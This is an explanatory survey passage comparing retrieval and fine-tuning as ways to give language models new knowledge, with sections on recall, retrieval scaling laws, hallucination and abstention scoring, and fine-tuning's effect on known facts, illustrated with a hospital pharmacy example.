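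The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Part of the gap may come from the task, since ten references are a tiny fraction of the works on climate change but nearly a third of those on rural dropout. Larger models do know more obscure work, though. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

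### Stored but hard to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions about the fact, two of them in the reverse direction, as in the reversal curse. A model passed the recall test only if it usually got each of the four right.

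GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read. Of the facts it had stored, it could immediately recall 84.6% from the most-read pages but only 63.3% from the least-read. Reasoning first raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the obscure ones.

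The tests exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling it. The facts are also less obscure than the goji interaction. They all come from Wikipedia, which developers almost always include in training data, whereas a hospital's internal protocol may not appear in any training data.

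Still, these results suggest that a search can help even when it returns nothing new, because a passage about the subject gives the model relevant text to work from, much as the storage test does.

### What a search can miss

A tool cannot retrieve a document that is not in its store. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missing documents on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of them correctly without looking anything up. The researchers then let it retrieve passages from five stores.

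| Contents of the store | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, public text version from November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia, public text version from June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Wikipedia, researchers' own text version from June 2025 | 69.0% |
| The researchers' version plus their other training datasets | 73.7% |
| The researchers' version plus the other web pages that the question writers cited | 85.2% |

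The two versions from June 2025 differ by 10 points. Fang and colleagues found that public versions often leave out tables, bulleted lists and the summary boxes beside articles. A hospital could lose its shortage list the same way, since the list is probably a table. If the software that converts files to text drops tables, the index won't include the list even though the file is in the folder.

The last row shows that many useful pages were missing from the other stores. Few of the cited pages outside Wikipedia were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training corpora draw on. A page that nobody collected can be missing from both the weights and the store, so their gaps overlap in such cases.

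Even with the cited pages in the store, the model got 15% of the questions wrong, either because the search missed the right passage or because the model misused it. Singh and colleagues found that passages often matched the topic of a question but lacked the name or date it asked for. Retrieval helped more on tests of knowledge when they added the correct answer to the query, which a real system cannot do, so poor search was part of the problem. Rare facts are also somewhat harder to find. Kandpal and colleagues' keyword search found the right passage slightly less often when few documents supported the answer.

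Other questions can't be answered from a single passage. If the pharmacist asks which herbal products the hospital's patients have reported taking with warfarin, a complete answer requires every relevant note. Singh and colleagues' system retrieves five passages of 900 tokens each, which fill its models' entire context, so it would leave out a sixth note however well it ranked them. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, also list reasoning across many documents as a known weakness of RAG. An agent can keep searching, but it can't know from the ten notes it has found whether an eleventh uses another name for the same product. Training is not an obvious remedy either, because the model would have to recall every relevant note.

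### An early comparison that favoured retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two routes on three 7-billion-parameter models. They either continued a model's pretraining on Wikipedia articles or let it retrieve passages from the same articles. The first tests covered five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons.

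The second test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional knowledge | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training on the articles and paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval, without training | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
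| Retrieval, with training on paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the store. The training was also light by later standards, with only ten paraphrases of each passage, and accuracy was still rising as the researchers added paraphrases. EntiGraph, which used far more rewriting, later achieved 80% of retrieval's gain on a different test.

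The last two rows are harder to dismiss. With retrieval, all three trained models scored worse than their untrained versions, but they should have scored at least as well if the two sources complemented each other. Training had apparently damaged their ability to use the passages.

### What training adds when the search fails

Bhushan and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, designed a training method called PA-RAG to avoid that damage. They used two IBM technical books published in 2024, after the release of their base model, Mistral 7B. A larger model wrote thousands of questions about each book, with several differently worded answers to each question. PA-RAG trains the model on these questions together with retrieved passages, which sometimes include the right one and sometimes are all irrelevant. Each question appears several times, so the model usually practises it both with and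 without the right passage, and it learns to use relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones.

For each test question, a search system fetched five passages from an index of 34 IBM publications. The researchers reported scores separately for questions where at least one passage came from the right chapter ("found") and those where none did ("missed"). The group averages imply that the search missed on nearly four questions in ten. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

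| Model | Book 1, found | Book 1, missed | Book 2, found | Book 2, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with retrieval | 93.4% | 61.1% | 73.2% | 58.6% |
| Trained to answer from memory, no retrieval | 84.1% | 83.8% | 70.7% | 69.4% |
| Trained to answer from memory, with retrieval | 86.8% | 71.9% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| PA-RAG, with retrieval | 98.1% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The "missed" columns show what trained-in knowledge adds. In them, PA-RAG scored 30 points higher than the untrained model on the first book and 25 points higher on the second. When the search succeeded, it still led by 5 and 14 points. A search counted as successful if it returned a passage from the right chapter, so the passage may still have lacked the answer.

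The third row shows the same damage that Ovadia and colleagues saw. A model that had learned to answer only from memory did worse on missed questions when given the irrelevant passages than when given none. Giving a trained model a search tool can therefore lower its accuracy unless its training included bad search results.

Another experiment shows that a model memorises less when the passages it sees during training contain the answer. In training, the researchers always supplied the right passages for questions about chapters 4 and 5 of the first book, and never for those about chapters 1 to 3. They then measured the share of words in the reference answers that the model reproduced. On chapters 4 and 5, when the search missed the right passages, the model reproduced 68.1%, compared with 75.0% for PA-RAG. On chapters 1 to 3, when the search found them, it reproduced 76.0%, compared with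 79.9% for PA-RAG, apparently because the model had learned to ignore passages about those chapters.

These results probably show training at its best. The test questions came from the same generated set as the training questions, so many of them must ask about facts the model had practised. PA-RAG also trains on questions and answers, so its results may not carry over to continued pretraining on the books themselves. The untrained model scored 61% on missed questions in the first book, so it could answer many of them from general knowledge or related passages. When the researchers tried 50 questions based on Wikipedia, which the base model had probably read, PA-RAG and the untrained model both scored 78%.

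### A scaling law for pretraining and retrieval

Bhushan and colleagues added knowledge to a finished model. Singh and colleagues varied pretraining itself. They trained models of the OLMo-2 design from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text from a corpus called DCLM. They then let the models retrieve from stores of different sizes, drawn from parts of the same corpus that the models had not read. Nine benchmarks covered general knowledge, science and common-sense reasoning. The results fit a formula in which $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the store, all in billions:

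$$L = \underbrace{A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + L_0}_{\text{loss without retrieval}} - \underbrace{C N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)}_{\text{gain from retrieval}}$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The other terms work as follows.

- $A N^{-\alpha}$ is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows.
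- $B D^{-\beta}$ is the part that comes from limited training data, and it shrinks with more pretraining.
- $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.
- $C$ sets how much retrieval helps on a given benchmark.
- $N^{-\delta}$ makes the gain depend on model size. If $\delta$ is positive, smaller models gain more.
- $(D/10N)^{-\zeta}$ makes the gain depend on the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. If $\zeta$ is positive, models with less training for their size gain more.
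- $\log(1+\eta R)$ makes the gain grow with the store, quickly at first and then slowly. The constant $\eta$ sets how early the slowdown begins.

Both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, $\delta$ was 0.604 and $\zeta$ was 0.258. A model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, would get a quarter of the gain from retrieval, since $10^{-0.604} \approx 0.25$. Training a model of fixed size on ten times as many tokens would leave 55% of the gain. By this measure, pretraining and retrieval are partial substitutes, because the more a model has learned, the less a store lowers its loss.

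How much a model gains from a given store depends fairly weakly on the model, though. The formula predicted results for new combinations of model and training data with an average error of 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler formula that assumes every model gains equally from a given store.

Singh and colleagues also used the formula to compare how much a token helps in the store and in pretraining. Up to about five pretraining tokens per parameter, additional pretraining was the better use of text. Past that point, each token in the store helped as much as several pretraining tokens, mainly because further pretraining then helped so little.

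### How large a store needs to be

Retrieval from a store with one token per model parameter, such as 1 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest gain the researchers measured. Larger stores, up to 20 tokens per parameter, added little more. The researchers could not determine from these measurements how small a store can be before the gain disappears, because the fitted value of $\eta$ reached the upper limit they had set.

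This result does not show that a hospital can safely discard most of its documents, because the stores were random samples of web text and the benchmarks mostly cover common subjects that many pages discuss. Any of those pages may help, so a modest sample is enough. The goji question depends on a handful of case reports, and a random sample would probably miss all of them. Fang and colleagues' results on SimpleQA fit this explanation, because adding the right pages raised accuracy by 16 points, while adding hundreds of billions of tokens of other text raised it by only 5.

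### Looking up what the model has already read

Language models can still benefit from looking up documents they were trained on. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, models with at least 728 million parameters kept 72–92% of the gain from retrieval when the text they searched was in their training data.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish between storing a fact and recalling it, which suggests one possible explanation. Retrieval may help a model use facts that it has stored but cannot recall from the question alone. Small models must also have failed to store much of what they read, and retrieval supplies those facts too. The experiment cannot show how much each effect contributes.

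The advantage of text that was not in the training data was largest for models with little pretraining and generally approached zero as pretraining increased. On common subjects, a new web page mostly repeats what earlier pages said. This would not hold for the December shortage list, which contains facts that no earlier text could have included.

### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

The finding that small models gain more is based on the probability of the correct answer. When Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks, both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ became negative on all six. By that measure, larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more.

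A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a small model answers a question with two options and, without a passage, gives the correct one a probability of 0.1% and the wrong one 0.3%. A passage that mentions both options raises these to 1% and 3%. The correct answer is ten times as likely as before, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model might start at 20% for the correct option and 22% for the wrong one, then move to 30% and 15% after reading the passage. The probability of the correct answer rises by only half, but the model switches from the wrong answer to the right one.

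To find where the reversal begins, the researchers used a measure between the two, the Brier loss:

$$\sum_j (q_j - y_j)^2$$

Here $q_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, rescaled so that the options sum to 1, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. On five of the six benchmarks, the Brier loss already showed the same pattern as accuracy, so the reversal appears as soon as the options' probabilities are measured relative to one another. This is probably because any passage on the right topic makes all the related options more probable, while working out which one it supports takes a more capable model. A pharmacist needs the right answer, so accuracy is the more relevant measure for them.

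### Larger models

Singh and colleagues tested only small models with one simple retrieval system, and they measured accuracy only on multiple-choice tests. Fang and colleagues asked a similar question with models of up to 77.8 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch, then let them retrieve from the training datasets. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The last column is an estimate of how much more pretraining computation a model would need to match its retrieval score without retrieval.

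| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The accuracy gain from retrieval fell from 12 points to 6 as the models grew, so Singh and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more does not extend to these sizes. But the larger models also made fewer errors without retrieval, and retrieval removed about 23% of errors at every size. These results therefore give no sign that larger models can do without it.

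Rereading helped here too. When the researchers limited the store to about as much text as each model had read in training, MMLU scores were almost as high as with the full datasets. Some test questions also appear in the training data, but removing documents that overlapped with them made little difference to MMLU scores.

Retrieval helped with more than recall. Its gains, measured as equivalent computation, were larger in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Llama 3.1 8B also improved from 48.7% to 56.8% on a set of mathematics problems, although nearly a third of those problems were in the datasets. Singh and colleagues found almost no benefit on school word problems, for which their system often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Fang and colleagues included specialised mathematics collections in their store and used a second model to rank the results, so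 the quality of the store and the search may explain much of the difference.

The largest of these models is far smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In all four direct comparisons of training and retrieval, the system searched only once, and the model answered from whatever came back. An agent could notice that the passages were irrelevant and try another query, so trained-in knowledge would have fewer failed searches to make up for. PA-RAG's gains of 25 to 30 points on missed questions may therefore overstate what training would add to an agent. However, training might also help an agent choose its searches, which these experiments do not measure.

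## Which route produces fewer false answers

When an assistant lacks a fact, it can say so or make something up. A test that counts only right answers gives both responses the same score, and most of the results so far come from such tests. But "I have no record of that combination" prompts the pharmacist to call a specialist, while an invented reassurance may lead to a bleed. Both the weights and the tools leave gaps, so the number of false answers depends partly on how often a model guesses when it lacks a fact.

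### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. In their proof, writing valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid, because any model that writes answers can also be used to judge them.

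1. Divide all plausible answers into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above $1/|E|$, and rejects it otherwise.
4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the false answers the model would write. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid answer, the model gives that answer little probability, and most of what is missing goes to errors.

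The result is

$$\text{share of false answers} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judge's error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers the judge accepts and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

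Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 100 people. It has learned 80 of them and has no information about the other 20, so for those it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the judge's cutoff is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the judge rejects every date for those 20 people, including the right ones. The judge is therefore wrong on 20% of the valid items and none of the errors, or 10% overall. With $\delta$ at zero, the share of false answers must be at least $2 \times 0.10 - 1/364$, or 19.7%. The actual share is 19.9%, since a random date is occasionally right.

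If the model instead replied "I don't know" for those 20 people, it would make no errors. This is consistent with the formula because $\delta$ would rise to 20%, since the model would give a lot of probability to a reply that never appears in the training text, which always states a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question.

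### What facts seen once reveal

For facts that follow no pattern, a developer can estimate how many a model never saw from the number it saw only once. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate, $s$, is then 20%. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also an estimate of the chance that the next birthday to come up would be one the data does not contain. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

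$$\text{share of false answers} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of mentions and $|E|$ the number of wrong answers to each question. In this example the minimum is about 18%. With only a million mentions and the same singleton rate, it would be about 8%, because the estimate is less certain.

A program that memorised every birthday in the data, including those that appear only once, would still have an error rate close to the theorem's minimum. Its errors would concern people whose birthdays never appeared, so the theorem does not mean that a model gets the once-seen facts wrong. Real models probably do worse, since they seem to need to see a fact restated many times to store it. For a pharmacy, a literature full of herb and drug combinations that each appear in a single case report suggests that many other combinations appear in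 none.

Models often invent academic references even though most published works are mentioned in several places, so rarity is not the only cause of false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases for storing lists of titles. This supports using tools to look up exact details such as titles, doses and batch numbers.

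### How grading rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. But developers compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave partial credit.

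They propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which simplifies to } p > t$$

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. It serves the same purpose as $\lambda$ in the earlier rule for when to call a tool. An assistant that is 40% sure of its answer about goji would score $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$ on average at the 75% threshold, so it should decline. Some school exams have long used such penalties. The proposal is new in stating the rule in each question, so that one model can adapt to different stakes, and in applying it to the main benchmarks instead of adding more special tests for hallucination.

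In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models each answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to a question agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

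| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Grok also beat Claude by 12 points on accuracy, though it gave far more wrong answers. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the check raised all four models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

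The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that developers have dropped safeguards for this reason. Kalai and colleagues also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Most benchmarks still rewarded guessing during that time, so such grading seems to slow progress without preventing it.

Search does not remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search fails to settle the question. Search also doesn't help when the model already has the information it needs. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no answer to find, so accuracy will never reach 100%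 however well models search. For example, if no one has studied the effects of taking goji with a certain new drug, the model should say so.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models follow the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether they do, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 short questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, with prompts based on those of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that never answers.

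Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. A test that reported only the rise from 20% to 91% would have made the models look cautious, although they were mostly reacting to the wording.

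The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence does not fully explain this. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model should give an answer that is 70% likely to be correct when the threshold is 50%, and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

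Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model rate whether its own answer was true, converted the ratings into probabilities using questions with known answers, and had a program use them to decide whether to give the answer. This method did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when the conversion was based on TriviaQA questions and tested on PopQA, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. A hospital that wanted such a filter would have to calibrate it on questions like its own.

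These models are small. The four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough at the higher penalties. Larger models can also be too cautious. Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

### Whether new facts make a model less reliable

Training a model on a subject should reduce its false answers about that subject, but it may increase them elsewhere. Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and simple questions derived from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

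The researchers first measured what the model already knew by collecting 170 answers to each question under varied prompts. A fact was "highly known" if the model's top answer was right under every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right under some, and "weakly known" if only randomly sampled answers were ever right. If all 170 answers were wrong, the fact was "unknown". They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions and answers from each group, and tested it on other questions that it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. They measured accuracy at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the training set, and again after 50 passes.

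| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from mixed training sets made almost no difference to that peak. In a linear fit to all the runs, accuracy fell in proportion to the share of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. The predicted loss at a share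 of 100% was 8.3 points, or 3 points on kinds of question that the training set did not include.

Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but the model then doesn't learn most of the new facts, so this doesn't help a hospital that wants to add knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set where half the facts were unknown, this cut wrong answers at the best point in training from 57% of test questions to about 22%. Right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and the model declined to answer the rest, so it would score lower on a test that counts declining as wrong.

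### Why similar names cause the most damage

That experiment used one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts left out of the training set. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

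The researchers reduced the loss to about 2 points with a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained on everything with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term grows as the model's predictions drift from the frozen copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model also kept its old knowledge, but it learned just 1% of the new facts. A developer who wants to teach a model how to answer, but not new facts, could train only those layers.

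To find out why learning new facts damages old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, accuracy dropped by 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for identifiers, with names that mixed the two in between.

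The model learned equally many facts in both cases, so it had not run out of room. The researchers explain the result with a simple account of memory, in which storing a new fact shifts the answers for other names in proportion to how similar their internal representations are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. This could be a particular problem in pharmacy, because drugs in the same class, such as statins, often have names with the same ending. A model that learns about a new statin might start to confuse the older ones, though these experiments did not include drug names.

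Interference may not be the only cause. A model that trains on thousands of answers it could not have known may also learn to answer whether or not it has the fact, which fits the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated kinds of question. But this habit cannot account for most of the damage in the later experiment, because the model learned it just as well from the identifiers as from the realistic names. *PRISM* (2026) describes another cause of error, identified in earlier research. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model pay less attention to the name in a question, so that it gives a generic answer even when it has stored the right one.

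Developers can limit the harm without removing every unknown fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces hallucination. Self-distillation also worked on more ordinary data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with the usual method and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

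### Does this apply to continued pretraining?

These experiments all used fine-tuning, mostly on questions and answers, so they do not directly show what happens when a model is trained on documents. Training on a monograph about a new drug does not teach a model to answer every question it receives, which removes one suspected cause of false answers. Interference between similar names should remain, because it depends on how the new text changes the weights.

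Results described earlier support this. Zucchet and colleagues' models lost recall of the original people while being trained on biographies of new ones. In Lin and colleagues' continued pretraining, a weakened model gave the wrong year's winner for an award, which looks like the same confusion between neighbouring facts. Mixing in older or more general text helped in both cases.

There is less evidence on whether continued pretraining makes a model guess more. The EntiGraph tests offered four choices and no way to decline, so they could not distinguish recall from lucky guesses. A hospital would need to test a trained model on three kinds of question: facts from the new documents, older facts about drugs with similar names, and questions with no known answer. A rise in confident replies to the last kind would be a reason not to use the model, even if its accuracy on the new documents had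 improved.

### When a tool introduces the error

A search can correct an answer that a model would get wrong from memory. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B which castle stands in the home city of the performer of *Never Too Loud*. Without tools, the model answered the Tower of London. With web search, it got three empty results before finding that the performer was Danko Jones, a band from Toronto, and correctly answering Casa Loma.

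In other examples, tools made matters worse. In one, the model had the correct value of an identifier in its weights, but a web search returned a different one, and a coding tool then used the wrong value in a calculation. The final answer was wrong, but checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake because the tool did the calculation as requested.

In another case, every search for an obscure historical fact came back empty, and the model replied that it had insufficient information. Żywot and colleagues describe this as a model dropping an answer it could have given correctly from memory, which loses a right answer without adding a false one. A hospital might accept that for a question about a drug interaction, but it would be an irritating failure for a question about how warfarin works.

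A model may also call a tool that does not exist. When asked what a character says in an online video, Qwen3-8B called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, until it reached its turn limit. Every call returned nothing. When the researchers let the model reason before acting, it identified the tool as missing and found the line with one web search. But reasoning also caused errors. Sometimes the model wrote a query designed to confirm a wrong guess, or treated a source as unavailable without trying to open it.

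A model can answer wrongly even when the text it retrieves contains the right answer. This was the case in about one in seven of the harmful searches that Mallen and colleagues recorded for GPT-3. A model can also cite a page for a claim that the page does not make. Accuracy tests don't detect this error when the claim is true, and a reader who trusts the link may never learn that the source does not support it.

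### When memory and a page disagree

A fixed rule to trust the page, or to trust memory, will produce avoidable errors. Suppose a page is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model's memory is right 95% of the time, as it might be on the mechanism of warfarin, the possible disagreements are as follows:

- Memory is right and the page wrong in $0.95 \times 0.20 = 19\%$ of cases.
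- The page is right and memory wrong in $0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%$.
- Both are wrong, in different ways, in $0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\%$.

When the two disagree, memory is therefore right in 19 of 24 cases, or 79%. If memory is right only 40% of the time, as it might be on goji, then by the same calculation the page is right in 71% of disagreements. These percentages are invented, and in practice the errors often come from the same source, because a mistake that many websites repeat is likely to be in the training data too.

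To make this choice well, a model would need to weigh its own confidence against the quality of the page. Żywot and colleagues found that in their harmful cases the model relied too much on the tool and discounted its own knowledge. Training a model to search from the start can strengthen that tendency, as when the Search-Native models followed false evidence. Developers can help by limiting searches to reliable sources. If the hospital's own database is right 99% of the time and the model's memory is right 95% of the time, the database is the better guide in most disagreements.

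### Error rates with and without search

Żywot and colleagues ran the same models with and without tools on five benchmarks. GAIA tests models on everyday research tasks, MuSiQue requires combining facts from several documents, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA and HLE contain expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy when a single model handled all the tools and did not reason before acting.

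| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B, tools | Qwen3-32B, no tools | Qwen3-32B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 4.8% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| MuSiQue | 4.0% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| AIME | 18.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 44.9% | 39.9% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| HLE | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Tools helped most on GAIA, where many tasks are impossible without a search or an attached file. On GPQA, whose science questions are hard even for people with web access, tools lowered both models' scores. The models answered 10 and 13 fewer of the 198 questions correctly. Either drop could be partly chance, but Żywot and colleagues attribute both to needless searches that overrode correct knowledge.

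In the best design for the smaller model, the model planned first and then delegated each search or calculation to a helper model. This design scored 58.6% on GPQA with reasoning and 42.4% without it. With reasoning, tool calls over the whole test fell from 72 to 5, so the improvement cannot have come from finding more information. The model seems to have gained from reasoning and from using the tools less.

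Accuracy counts false answers and refusals alike as failures. The entity scores of Wu and colleagues are a better measure of false answers because they give the share of claims that were correct. By that measure, compulsory search halved the share of false claims for Gemma 3 27B and cut it by more than a third for GPT-OSS-120B. It barely helped GPT-5.5, which made far fewer false claims to begin with.

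The consistency check had a larger effect on SimpleQA, where it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three frontier models, but the tests are too different to compare directly. The check also removed some right answers, whereas a good search adds them.

An assistant could search, answer the question twice, and decline to answer if the two results disagree. This should catch many made-up answers, because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer the second time. It would be less effective when the search returns a page with an error, since both answers could repeat it.

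## How each route copes with facts that change

The consistency check is designed to catch guesses, so it can miss outdated facts. A model trained when amoxicillin was in short supply may say so twice in a row and pass, even if the shortage ended in August. A document store can be out of date too, so the comparison depends on how quickly each source becomes outdated and how much work it takes to update.

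### How quickly answers go out of date

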